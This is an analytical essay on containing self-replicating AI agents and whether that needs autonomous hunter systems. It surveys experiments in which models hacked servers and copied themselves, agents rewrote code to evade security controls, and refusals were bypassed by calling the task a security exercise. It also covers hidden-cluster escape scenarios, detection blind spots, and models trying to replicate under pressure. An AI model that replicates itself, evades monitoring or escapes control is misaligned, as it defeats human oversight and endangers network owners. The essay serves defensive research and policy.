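# Whether containing autonomously replicating AI requires autonomous pursuer systems

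## What is an autonomously replicating AI, and what would containing it mean?

An AI system replicates autonomously when it sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. Researchers have produced this behaviour in test networks. Containing it outside a laboratory would mean finding and disabling the copies, probably at several companies and in several countries at once. It is an open question whether people with limited tools could do this or would need other AI systems that search for the copies continuously and act without human approval at each step.

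*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that very capable AI could consist of many separate services, each doing a limited task, instead of a unified agent. This raises the question of whether any job requires such an agent. Hunting a runaway AI may be one such job. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the RAND research institute, considered what might stop an AI that had already spread around the world. One option was a "hunter/killer AI" that would spread after it and remove it.

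### Weights, harnesses and copies

A trained language model is a file of numbers, called weights. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) worked with a file of about 119 gigabytes in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* puts the weights of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, at over a terabyte.

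The file of weights does nothing on its own. It has to be run by an inference server, a program that loads the weights into memory and answers requests. Turning those answers into actions takes a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The harness passes the model's output to the computer as commands, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step. A model running in a harness is an agent. The harness can be ordinary software. Air and colleagues at the security group Palisade Research used freely available coding assistants for some models and, for others, a custom program whose only tool was a command line.

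A copy is one running instance of a replicating AI system, together with what it needs to continue on its own. Air and colleagues define copying as transferring the prompt, the weights and the harness, and they counted a replication as successful once the new instance answered requests. They used a separate, stricter test for whether it could then attack another machine. The difference matters to a defender because an instance that answers requests but cannot spread takes up one machine and adds nothing to growth. A weights file on a disk with nothing running is not a copy, but a surviving copy or a person could later start an instance from it, and a search for running programs would miss the file.

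The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) divides replication into three stages: a model obtains computing power, copies itself onto it and keeps access to it. AISI cautions that a model able to do all the component tasks may still fail at the whole. Defenders who remove copies target the third stage. A copy is lost when it loses its machine, whether because the owner wiped the disk or because the rent went unpaid.

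### Who holds the off switch

A weight-based replicator runs its own weights on the machines it occupies. Zhou and Freeman (2026) use this term in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, and point out that such a replicator has no central point that anyone could shut off. A running copy needs electricity and, to spread further, a network connection. Whoever controls a machine can stop only the copy on that machine. In one of the Palisade runs, for example, the original and its three copies were, after three steps, on machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, hosted by three companies.

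A minority of successful runs in the Palisade experiments were a partial exception. In these, the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from the previous machine. Hugging Face could close that route by removing the file, but copies already running could still pass on their own weights.

An access-based replicator works through bought or stolen access to a model that someone else hosts. It copies to each new machine the harness, the instructions and stored memories that shape the agent's behaviour, and a key for sending requests to the model company. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes this from the more familiar worry that AI systems will copy their own weights elsewhere, which is hard for current models partly because the files are so large and partly because some companies have begun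 to add safeguards against it. The model company can stop every copy that relies on a key at once by revoking that key. However, it first has to recognise the copies among its customers, and a replicator with keys to several companies survives until all of them act. The replicator might also install a downloadable model and continue as a weight-based replicator.

Published definitions differ on whether access-based replicators count. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) excludes them because it requires the agent to replicate its model weights, application code and runtime environment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes both kinds, since it requires only that AI systems create copies of themselves, spread across computing infrastructure and adapt to obstacles without human assistance. It also claims that once replication is reliable, monitoring requests to models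 and shutting down servers become ineffective. That seems too strong. Monitoring requests is useless against copies that run their own weights, because they send no requests to a model company, but it is probably the best tool against access-based copies. Shutting down a server still removes the copies running on it, but not those running elsewhere.

Experiments do not always fit this distinction neatly. In Anthropic's test of replication across a network, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and directed the installation of a much smaller model on each target, according to Tom's Hardware. GLM-5.2 therefore did not copy itself, and switching off that server would presumably have ended the spread. Likewise, when Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models, which have no access to their own weights, the models installed a Qwen model (from the Chinese company Alibaba) on the target.

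Some of the vocabulary comes from ordinary malware. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer unaided. A weight-based replicator that spreads by hacking is a worm with a model inside it, and Zhou and Freeman expect that, unlike other malware, it could work out how to run on unfamiliar devices. A botnet is a network of hacked machines that someone runs for one purpose, usually by sending orders from command servers. If defenders seize those servers, the machines stay infected but receive no more orders. Access-based replicators have a similar weak point in the model company, which has good reason to help defenders, unlike the criminals who own a botnet's command servers. A weight-based replicator may have no such weak point, because each copy can decide what to do next on its own.

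### A hypothetical case of 200 copies

Suppose a weight-based replicator has 200 running copies, with 120 in accounts at commercial cloud companies, 60 on hacked home and office devices, and 20 on servers rented from a bulletproof hosting company. Bulletproof hosting companies knowingly ignore abuse complaints and takedown requests.

Cloud companies own the hardware that the 120 cloud copies run on, and they can suspend an account quickly. But they have to know which accounts to suspend, and a copy running a model on rented processors may look much like a paying customer doing the same thing.

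The 60 devices have perhaps 60 owners, most of whom have no idea that anything is wrong. No single body can order all of them to clean their machines. An internet provider could disconnect a device, or someone could reach into it remotely and delete the copy, which means altering a machine without its owner's consent. (These 60 are also the least realistic part of the case at present. According to Tom's Hardware, the models that fit on cheap household devices cannot yet complete the whole replication sequence reliably, and the models that can complete it do not fit. A powerful office workstation is a more plausible home.)

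The remaining 20 copies are at the bulletproof host, where the people who could shut them down know about the problem and refuse. That leaves the police and courts of the country where the servers are, if they are willing to act, and the network companies that carry the host's traffic.

If the same 200 copies were access-based and all used one company's model, that company could cut off their access in an afternoon, provided it could identify them. The harnesses would remain on the 200 machines, inactive until something gave them another model to call.

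### Containment, suppression and eradication

Containing a replicating AI means stopping the number of copies from growing. Suppression goes further and keeps the number low. Eradication means removing every copy. People often use "containment" for all three, which hides a good deal of disagreement about what defenders would need.

A replicator's growth can be measured by its doubling time, which is how long the number of copies takes to double when nobody removes any. Zhou and Freeman think this might be a matter of days for a replicator running on household devices. Suppose the 200 copies start 50 new ones a week. Defenders who remove 50 a week have contained the replicator, even if 200 copies keep running for years. If they first cut the number to 20 and then remove new copies as fast as they appear, they have suppressed it. Defenders can do either without reaching the bulletproof host,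 as long as they remove each copy that starts elsewhere quickly enough.

Eradication requires removing every running copy. If the defenders clear all the cloud accounts and devices and then stop, the remaining 20 copies will grow back to 200 in about 17 days at a doubling time of five days. The defenders also have to delete the stored weights files, or at least remove anything that might start them up. Deciding when the job is finished is difficult, because the searchers may find nothing either because no copies are left or because they looked in the wrong places.

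The case for hunting systems could therefore differ between containment and eradication. Cloud companies with limited tools might be able to contain the replicator but not eradicate it. Conversely, containment in the first days might require speed that only automatic systems have, while a slow legal campaign against a single host could eliminate the last 20 copies.

Vermeer draws a related distinction between hindering a rogue AI's actions, stopping or slowing its proliferation, and eradicating it. Vermeer thinks that halting traffic routing on the global internet might contain a rogue AI but would not eradicate it, and people would then have to organise the eradication without the internet. Hindering is a useful addition to the list because the number of copies is only a rough guide to harm. One copy with access to a hospital's systems could do more harm than a hundred idle ones. But the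 RAND paper covers only the most extreme incidents, in which the AI threatens human well-being and the continuity of government. It deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which are most of what defenders have in the 200-copy case.

### Bounded tools and autonomous pursuers

A bounded tool does a specified task on specified machines for a limited time. It resembles Drexler's services, which *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) summarises as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. An autonomous pursuer keeps hunting, chooses its own next targets and acts on networks without approval for each step.

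Many real and proposed systems fall between these descriptions. They differ in five properties: how long the system runs, who picks the next target, how much of the network it can reach, whether it may alter other people's machines, and whether it copies itself. Each property can vary independently, as some typical cases show.

| System | How long it runs | Who picks the next target | Reach | Alters other people's machines? | Copies itself? |
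|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan that an engineer starts on a list of servers | Minutes or hours | The engineer | The listed servers | No | No |
| Antivirus program on a laptop | Years | The program, among the files it finds | One laptop | No, only its owner's | No |
| Scanner that maps the public internet | Continuously | The program | Most public addresses | No | No |
| Cloud company's automatic abuse system | Continuously | The program | The company's own data centres | It can suspend customers' accounts | No |
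| Hunter/killer AI, as Vermeer describes it | As long as the hunt lasts | The AI | Any system the rogue AI has reached | Yes | Yes |

The cloud company's abuse system meets much of the definition of an autonomous pursuer, and few people find it alarming. It works on hardware the company owns, under terms its customers accepted, and staff can switch it off. People disagree mostly about pursuers with broad access to networks their operators do not own. Reading from such networks is also very different from changing things on them. Anyone can look at what a machine shows to the public internet, but in many countries deleting a program from a stranger's machine can be a crime, even when the program is malicious.

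An autonomous pursuer does not have to copy itself. It could run on a few large computers under its operators' control and reach its targets over the network. If it does copy itself, its operators face a version of the problem they set out to solve, because recalling it means finding and stopping every copy.

None of the five properties is a measure of intelligence. A very capable model is still a bounded tool if it spends an hour reading a cloud company's logs, gives the company's staff a list of suspicious accounts and stops, whereas a crude program that moves between networks deleting whatever matches a pattern is an autonomous pursuer. So even if defenders need very capable AI to recognise the copies, it doesn't follow that the AI needs standing authority to pursue them.

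## How well can AI systems copy themselves today?

In tests, AI systems can now break into a machine, install a working copy of a model on it and, less reliably, have that copy do the same. They were much worse at this in 2025. But every test so far has made a different part of the job easy, so the tests' success rates can't be compared directly.

### The picture in 2025

In 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover AISI's three stages of replication and a fourth skill, getting a model's weights out of its owner's storage. AISI found that the leading models of the time posed no credible threat of replicating but succeeded at many of the components. It found them good at obtaining machines, for example through a hosting company's website, but weaker at installing themselves on those machines and at keeping access. One of the harder tasks tested whether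 an agent could deploy a copy of itself across a small network and whether the copy could then repeat the process.

The best-known RepliBench result is that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups. Allowing ten attempts overstates how well a replicator would do if it had one rented account and a mistake would close it, but overstates this less if the replicator can fail on nine machines and move on to a tenth. As Air and colleagues point out, RepliBench scored the skills separately and never tested them in one continuous run.

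Researchers at Fudan University in China ran a whole copying sequence, but without a break-in. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, they gave a harness to each of two models that anyone can download, one from Meta with 70 billion parameters and one from Alibaba with 72 billion, and told it to copy itself. (Parameters are the learned numbers in the weights file.) Meta's model produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. In one scenario the model had to notice that it was about to be shut down and copy itself first, and in another the copy had to make a further copy. The models dealt with some obstacles they hadn't been prepared for, such as missing files and conflicting programs, and sometimes restarted the machine to clear an error.

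In a later Fudan test, which Air and colleagues cite, a model less than half that size reached 70%, again with direct access to the target. An administrator watching these machines could have looked for one obvious sign, a second inference server starting up and filling the processors' memory. The Fudan results show that copying a model is fairly ordinary system administration once someone has provided the machine, but they offer almost no evidence about getting the machine.

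### Palisade adds the break-in

In its experiments of May 2026, Palisade combined hacking and replication by instructing an agent to break into a named server and install a full copy of a model and its harness there. The server ran a web application with a single, deliberately easy flaw. The application also stored the login details for the server itself, which real web applications rarely do.

The results below exclude runs in which the model refused the task. The Claude models installed Qwen3.5-122B, which has 122 billion parameters, and the Qwen models installed themselves.

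| Model | Took control of the target | Left a copy that answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 runs | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
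| Qwen3.5-35B | 9 of 25 | 0 of 25 (0%) |

The rise from 6% to 81% in under a year reflects improvement in moving a very large file and getting an inference server working on an unfamiliar machine. Opus 4 already took control of the target every time, but it got the weights onto the target in only 8 runs and had a model answering requests in 2. The targets were too easy to show whether models also got better at breaking in.

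The 81% figure also covers only the first copy. Opus 4.6 leaves behind a Qwen model, which then has to make the next copy at roughly Qwen's own success rate. When Air and colleagues tested later steps, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third, and in most of those runs the experimenters' software launched each step. When the agents had to launch the next step themselves, 2 of 32 runs with the same model succeeded.

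The chain across four countries ran from start to finish on a single prompt. Qwen3.6-27B made the three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. They had rented a suitable machine for each step and arranged the network so that the name in the prompt always led to the next machine. The agent therefore never had to search the internet for a victim with a powerful graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs large models. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck for replication outside a laboratory, but they didn't test this.

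Refusals lowered the totals. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of the 36 runs in which it cooperated, but it refused in another 46. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs at the first step. Refusals are not much of a defence, because describing the task as a security exercise often got past them, and anyone who has a model's weights can train them out.

The target servers had no intrusion detection, no web firewall and no limit on how fast an agent could send requests. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He expected much less alarming results in a company network with even moderate monitoring.

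A defender watching the Palisade targets could have seen a large transfer of data (about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B), a new inference server, unusual GPU activity and network scans. These signs are hard to tell apart from normal work at companies that use AI, which routinely move large models and start inference servers. The agents also moved the weights by several different methods and set up each copy differently, so a search for one fixed pattern would have missed some. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, which leaves little time for a person to decide whether an alert is real.

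### The Toronto worm

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released a replicating agent into a whole network instead of pointing it at a named target. The group, led from the University of Toronto, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. In each of 15 runs, they started the worm on one machine, gave it no information about the network and left it alone for seven days.

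On average the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and put copies on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. In the longest chain, seven generations of copies followed one another. (The paper equates the 23.1 machines with 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches the share of the 31.3 flaws that the worm correctly identified on average.)

The model was an unmodified download from 2025 that fits on one data-centre GPU. Earlier evaluations had judged models of this size too weak for such work, and Guan and colleagues think the harness made the difference. Their harness split the attack into phases, kept notes between steps, supplied reference material when the model needed it and forced the model to drop an approach that kept failing. Individual attempts were still fragile, and the worm got as far as it did because many copies kept trying. A better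 harness might change whether a given model can replicate, which is a reason to be careful with any claim that it can't.

Many small devices cannot run such a model, so a copy on one of them sent its prompts to copies on machines with GPUs. At the start of a run, GPU machines outside the network processed these prompts, standing in for earlier victims. A copy that can't run the model can't continue alone, so 20.4 overstates the number of independent copies.

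Guan and colleagues argue that the worm had no single point of failure, because surviving copies sent their queries to another GPU machine when one became unavailable and could reinfect cleaned machines. Their argument holds only while at least one GPU machine remains available. Most company networks have few of them, and steady queries from small devices would help to show which ones the worm relies on. Defenders might therefore do better to target those machines first than to clean every infected device in turn.

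The researchers made it easy for the worm to spread by giving every machine at least one exploitable flaw and running no security software that could detect or resist it. For safety reasons, they also left out features that would have helped the worm hide or survive removal, and the worm didn't try to cover its tracks or limit its traffic. This would have made a defender's job easy, but the experiment included no defender. It therefore measures how far a worm can spread unopposed, not how fast defenders would have had to work or what tools they would have needed.

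Two of its findings are relevant to tools. The worm read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended. Administrators can stop an ordinary worm by patching the fixed set of flaws it uses, but patching one flaw closes only one of this worm's routes. The agent also sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls on the machine it occupied, so Guan and colleagues put their containment outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not reach it. Antivirus software on an infected laptop has no such protection, but a cloud company does, because it controls the layer beneath its customers' machines.

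### Anthropic's television boxes

The Palisade and Toronto replicators both needed data-centre GPUs, which only a small fraction of machines on the internet have. In a report of 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman studied whether a replicator could run on cheap household devices instead, using separate experiments for different parts of the problem.

One experiment split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 off-brand Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. That is very little for an agent that has to read error messages and try again.

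Another experiment tested whether Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, could set up inference on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, including small developer boards, Macs and servers. Agents did better when they inherited notes from earlier attempts. Their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% later, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. A population of copies could improve in this way without anyone retraining the model.

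The replication test used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers removed nearly all the difficulty of breaking in by leaving a debugging port open with no password on each device, so they describe the results as an upper bound. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

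GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and the model it installed on each device, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, has 8 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that no other downloadable model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models could ask a larger model for help but failed to make useful requests.

Capable models therefore need far more memory than cheap devices have. The television boxes had 4 gigabytes each, so it would take more than 250 of them just to hold GLM-5.2's terabyte of weights. Smaller models fit but make mistakes when they have to combine the steps. At home, Saxton ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices to control, and it switched on a garage light that wasn't on the list. This was one informal test of a model much smaller than Anthropic's, so it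 is only weak evidence of how serious the problem is.

The gap looks narrower in Palisade's results. Zhou and Freeman say that models of 30 billion parameters and under can complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. Yet Qwen3.6-27B, which is within that range, copied itself across four machines in Palisade's tests. The two groups used different harnesses and very different targets. Palisade's targets were ordinary Linux servers with an 80-gigabyte GPU, for which standard software exists, while Anthropic's imitated consumer devices. I think the two results together suggest that small models can sometimes replicate on good hardware but not yet on bad hardware.

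Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's present ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. This projection calls for caution, partly because it rests on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a measure of general ability and does not measure replication. Matching GLM-5.2 would also mean matching it on a test in which the targets were left open to entry. And a more capable small model would still be slow on a television box. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic estimates Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to set up inference on a new host and the 26-billion-parameter model 71 to 150 hours, while ordinary malware can start working within seconds.

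Even a huge population of such devices would have modest computing power. The Kimwolf botnet, made up mostly of Android television boxes, infected more than two million devices. Anthropic estimates that a fleet of that size could run about 133,000 instances of the 26-billion-parameter model, with a combined output equal to that of roughly 40 H100s, which are no longer the newest data-centre GPUs. A replicator could get as much computing power by taking over a few well-equipped servers. It would probably also be easier to find there, because the servers' owners pay for the electricity and expect the machines to be doing other work.

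Outside experts disagreed about how much the findings matter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested in September that AI might take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet within a year or sooner. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) calls the October report apparently the first attempt to explain how this could happen, and notes that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the report, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility was reasonable to consider but said that nobody yet knows how likely it is. Martin's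 criticism applies more to Amodei's claim than to the experiments, whose limits Zhou and Freeman state themselves.

### Would anyone notice the weights moving?

A common objection is that a replicating model is too big to hide. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. That seems right for large models. A home connection uploading at 20 megabits a second would need about 13 hours to send Palisade's 119 gigabytes, and most households would notice the slow internet even if they did not know the cause.

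The objection is weaker in a data centre, where transfers of this size are routine. A copy that downloads its weights from a public library also looks much like a developer doing the same. The objection hardly applies to small models. Saxton's model was a 768-megabyte file. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, an amount of data a household could easily use watching films in an evening.

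Running a small model can be easier to notice than copying it, though. If 15 television boxes share a model, they have to exchange data for every token, and Tom's Hardware expects this to make the activity very easy to detect. Detection still requires someone to be monitoring. Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026) lists the defences Anthropic suggests, including watching for large transfers of model files, unusual communications and devices that scan for other devices. Internet providers are better placed to watch for these signs than the owners of the boxes are.

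The objection does not apply to access-based replicators. The agents that *Personality self-replicators* describes need to copy only a few text files, and a transfer that small would not stand out by its size. The evidence is in the model company's records, so a defender who monitors only network traffic could miss it.

### Has it happened outside a laboratory?

As of mid-October 2026, nobody had publicly documented a self-sustaining AI replicator on real networks. In *TVs, appliances could become launchpads for AI-driven attacks*, Kumari quotes Jaydeep Singh, head of the security company Kaspersky's Indian business: "we have not yet seen a fully autonomous AI worm spreading across real networks". Scripps News reports that Anthropic had not seen a full rogue replicator either.

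This absence is stronger evidence against some kinds of replicator than others. Security companies have software on many machines, so they would probably have soon noticed a worm as noisy as the Toronto one. They would be less likely to notice a few copies running in paid cloud accounts and using a model company's service like any other customer.

AI agents have broken into real organisations without permission, including three that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 its models had compromised during misconfigured security tests. Opus 4 could already break into Palisade's easy targets every time. But sustained replication also requires each copy to find suitable hardware, install itself, stay there while the owner or host tries to remove it, and produce at least one successor on average before it is lost. No published experiment has tested all of these steps together.

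The main experiments also don't show that a model would start replicating on its own initiative, since the researchers told the models to do it. Air and colleagues cite evaluations by AISI that found no spontaneous attempts, even though success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and came under operational pressure. Whether models would replicate unprompted may matter less to defenders than it seems, because a person could launch a replicator deliberately, and the copies would be just as hard to remove.

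## Why would containment need an autonomous pursuer?

The case for autonomous pursuers rests on five premises, some of which could be true while others are false:

- Copies spread faster than people can decide what to do about them.
- Copies change their behaviour when someone hunts them.
- Nobody knows where all the copies are.
- Some copies run on machines whose owners will not help.
- The hunt has no natural end.

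Each premise supports a different property of a pursuer. The replicating AI's fast spread is a reason to let the pursuer act without waiting for approval, and its changing behaviour is a reason to let the pursuer choose its own next target. Unknown locations are a reason to give the pursuer wide access to networks. Machine owners who won't help are a reason to let it alter their machines without consent, and a hunt that never ends is a reason to keep it running for years. None of the five premises is directly a reason to let the pursuer copy itself.

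### Evidence for and against each premise

The evidence on speed is mixed. Palisade's agents could make a copy within an hour on prepared targets, but a television box would probably take more than a day. People can also be slow. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes a crisis exercise in which attribution to proliferating rogue agents came about a week into the game. A pursuer would not have saved that week unless it was already running, because officials are unlikely to release one against an enemy they haven't identified. The premise that replicators outpace people would gain support if a replicator in ordinarily defended networks doubled its numbers in less time than an on-call engineer takes to approve a removal, and would lose support if growth stalled for lack of suitable hardware.

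The Toronto worm could adapt to security controls, but it faced no defender, so it is only weak evidence of how copies would respond to being hunted. A better test would include active defenders and check whether the surviving copies learned to avoid whatever had exposed the others.

The premise would be weaker if defenders could rely on signs that copies cannot avoid producing. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out that even a superintelligence would operate within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. For example, a weight-based copy has to hold its weights in memory and use electricity, and an access-based copy has to send requests to a model company. But such signs help only where they are unusual, and busy GPUs are normal in a data centre.

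The locations of some copies will almost certainly be unknown at the start of an outbreak. The need for a pursuer depends more on how many remain unknown after cloud companies, internet providers and model companies have searched their own records. Researchers could test this by planting copies at several companies. If the companies found nearly all of them, there would be little need for a system that searches everywhere. If the copies stayed hidden until someone combined the companies' records, the case for wide access would be stronger, but permission to read the records might be enough.

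Owners who "will not help" do so for different reasons. Most owners of hacked devices don't know about the problem, so defenders need a better way to reach them. A bulletproof host's refusal is a stronger reason to alter the machine without consent, unless defenders can cut the host's connections instead. To assess that case, we would need to know how many copies survive on machines whose owners refuse to help, and whether those copies can start spreading again elsewhere.

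The last premise is probably true of eradication, since searchers can't prove that they have removed the final copy. When the weights are public, anyone can start a new outbreak from a download. Somebody therefore has to keep looking, but no single system has to run the whole time. An organisation could run a separate search each morning for ten years. Repeated outbreaks after quiet periods would show that the campaign has to last. Justifying one continuous system would also require evidence that something important is lost each time a search stops, such as knowledge that the next search can't get from a written record.

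### METR's hidden clusters

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, made a more detailed argument about unknown locations in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). In it, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes considered AI agents that operate outside anyone's control, earn money (through online fraud, for example) and spend it on processors to run more copies. To avoid shutdown, the agents spread their copies over many clusters, or groups of linked computers, and conceal who controls each one. Authorities who raid one cluster leave the others running. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication. They thought that agents that competently used known methods of staying anonymous could probably hide most of their clusters, which would make it impractical to shut them all down.

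Hidden clusters would also add a new kind of owner who won't help with containment. If a replicator buys processors through a shell company, the registered owner is a front for the replicator.

It is less clear that an autonomous pursuer would help against such clusters. From outside, a well-hidden cluster looks like any other customer of an internet provider, and the agents running it would presumably leave few ways in. Records of processor sales, bank transfers, cloud bills and electricity use might offer better clues. Companies and governments hold these records and can share them, or a court can order their release. A pursuer with authority to break into suspicious machines would still lack the records unless it also broke into the systems that hold them. METR's scenario therefore makes the agents harder to track down, but it mostly strengthens the case for investigators with wide access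 to records.

METR still treats rogue replication as a threat but has judged particular models unlikely to carry it out. In November 2025, it described OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk incremental improvement in this respect. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. The assessment covered only that model, which is now nearly a year old, so it is a poor guide to newer ones.

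METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) considers it plausible that these agents were capable of starting a small "rogue deployment" and had some reason to do so. In a rogue deployment, agents keep working on their own and nobody at the company knows about it. Staff might find it hard to notice such a deployment. But as long as it stayed on the company's own machines, they would not need anyone else's permission to remove it, so the premise about unhelpful owners would not apply.

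### Vermeer's hunter/killer AI

In choosing options for countering a rogue AI, Vermeer looked for ones that could have global reach and that the United States could use alone and at short notice. Besides AI tools, he considered nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse might wreck the AI's hardware, and a shutdown of the global internet. He found that both could do enormous damage without reliably stopping the AI.

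Vermeer leaves out anything that requires lengthy cooperation, and so assumes that other owners and governments can't be asked in time. Hunter/killer AI looks necessary partly because he excludes these slower alternatives. He acknowledges that planning before a crisis would make other options available, including coordinated local, regional and national responses.

He sets three minimum requirements for hunter/killer AI. It must be able to break into systems, establish itself there and run its own processes. It must be able to disrupt, contain or eradicate an adversary that adapts and has substantial computing power. It must also remain under human control or be effectively aligned with humans.

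Vermeer assumes that the first requirement is achievable, because a rogue AI that had spread around the world would already have shown that AI can hack this well. This inference seems weak, because skill at hacking doesn't guarantee a way into a particular machine, and a copy of the rogue AI that fixes the flaw it came in through also locks out the hunter. Vermeer notes this problem himself in discussing "digital vermin", a second kind of AI tool that would copy itself widely and occupy processors with useless calculations, leaving fewer for the rogue AI. Digital vermin would ideally have a kill switch, but he treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it.

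Vermeer's main worry about hunter/killer AI is that the second and third requirements may be "mutually exclusive". A rogue AI does not wait for permission, so a hunter that must wait, or that may not enter certain systems, gives it time to move and places to hide. Vermeer considers having a separate guardrail AI watch over the hunter, but thinks this might restrict the hunter so much that it could no longer compete. He offers this as a possibility, without experimental support. Researchers could test it by running hunters with different restrictions against the same replicator in an isolated network. If even small restrictions made the hunters fail, that would support his worry.

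But he also suggests that the defenders could have more computing power. The rogue AI might have to gather it from scattered devices while fighting their defences, whereas the hunter could have whole data centres. This could outweigh the disadvantage of the restrictions if capability depends on computing power. The difference could be very large for replicators on household devices, since even millions of television boxes have little computing power in total.

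More computing power would help a hunter read logs, recognise copies and plan, but it would help much less with opening a locked machine or persuading a host to cooperate. A hunter has this advantage only if it stays in its operators' data centres, because one that copies itself onto television boxes has to run on the same poor hardware as its target. Greater computing power is Vermeer's best reason for thinking that a controlled hunter could win, and it is also a reason against having the hunter spread.

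Vermeer classes hunter/killer AI as "tool AI", meaning narrow models with their agency removed or restricted. But he also says it may need the same independence as the rogue AI, in which case it wouldn't fit his definition. The label could mislead governments, because a tool sounds like something that does its task and stops. Vermeer rates the AI tools as more likely to work than his other options, but calls them highly speculative.

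### Dividing the hunt among services

The opposing case is that defenders could divide even a difficult, changing task among services with limited goals. Drexler's example is engineering design. One service discusses with people what they want, and another turns their answers into exact specifications. Others propose, simulate and score designs until one is good enough. A library stores useful results for later projects. The whole system adapts to what it learns, but no component has the task of bringing about some state of the world.

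A hunt could work in a similar way. Investigators would describe the copies they were looking for, and one service would turn the description into detection rules. A second would test the rules on old records, and a third would run them for an hour at a cloud company that had agreed to the search. People would review the results and decide where to search next. When the copies changed their behaviour, the next round would use new rules.

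Drexler's discussion of medical research suggests why this might be safer. He argues that nobody needs to give one AI a task as broad as curing cancer, because medical research consists of many different tasks, with human oversight built in. He is responding to the worry that an AI given that task might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments, since its instructions did not forbid this. "Remove every copy of the rogue AI, wherever it is" is similarly broad. A single system pursuing it might have reason to seize machines or keep itself running in case a copy remained. A service that tests detection rules for an hour has much less reason to do either.

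Drexler accepts that AI may have to control some actions directly because they must happen fast, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading. He distinguishes these tactical actions from strategy, where he thinks quality matters more than speed and people have time to choose among options that AI suggests. A strategy people approved in advance can still include fast responses. His example is American nuclear strategy, which officials revise over years and decades but which provides for immediate retaliation.

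This weakens the argument from speed, because people can approve a policy in advance instead of approving each removal. A cloud company could authorize its system to suspend accounts for up to 24 hours, pending staff review, if they meet certain conditions. But the concession also brings Drexler closer to his opponents, because a system following such a policy acts without approval for each step, which is part of the definition of an autonomous pursuer. The important differences are how much the policy covers, whose machines it applies to and when it expires.

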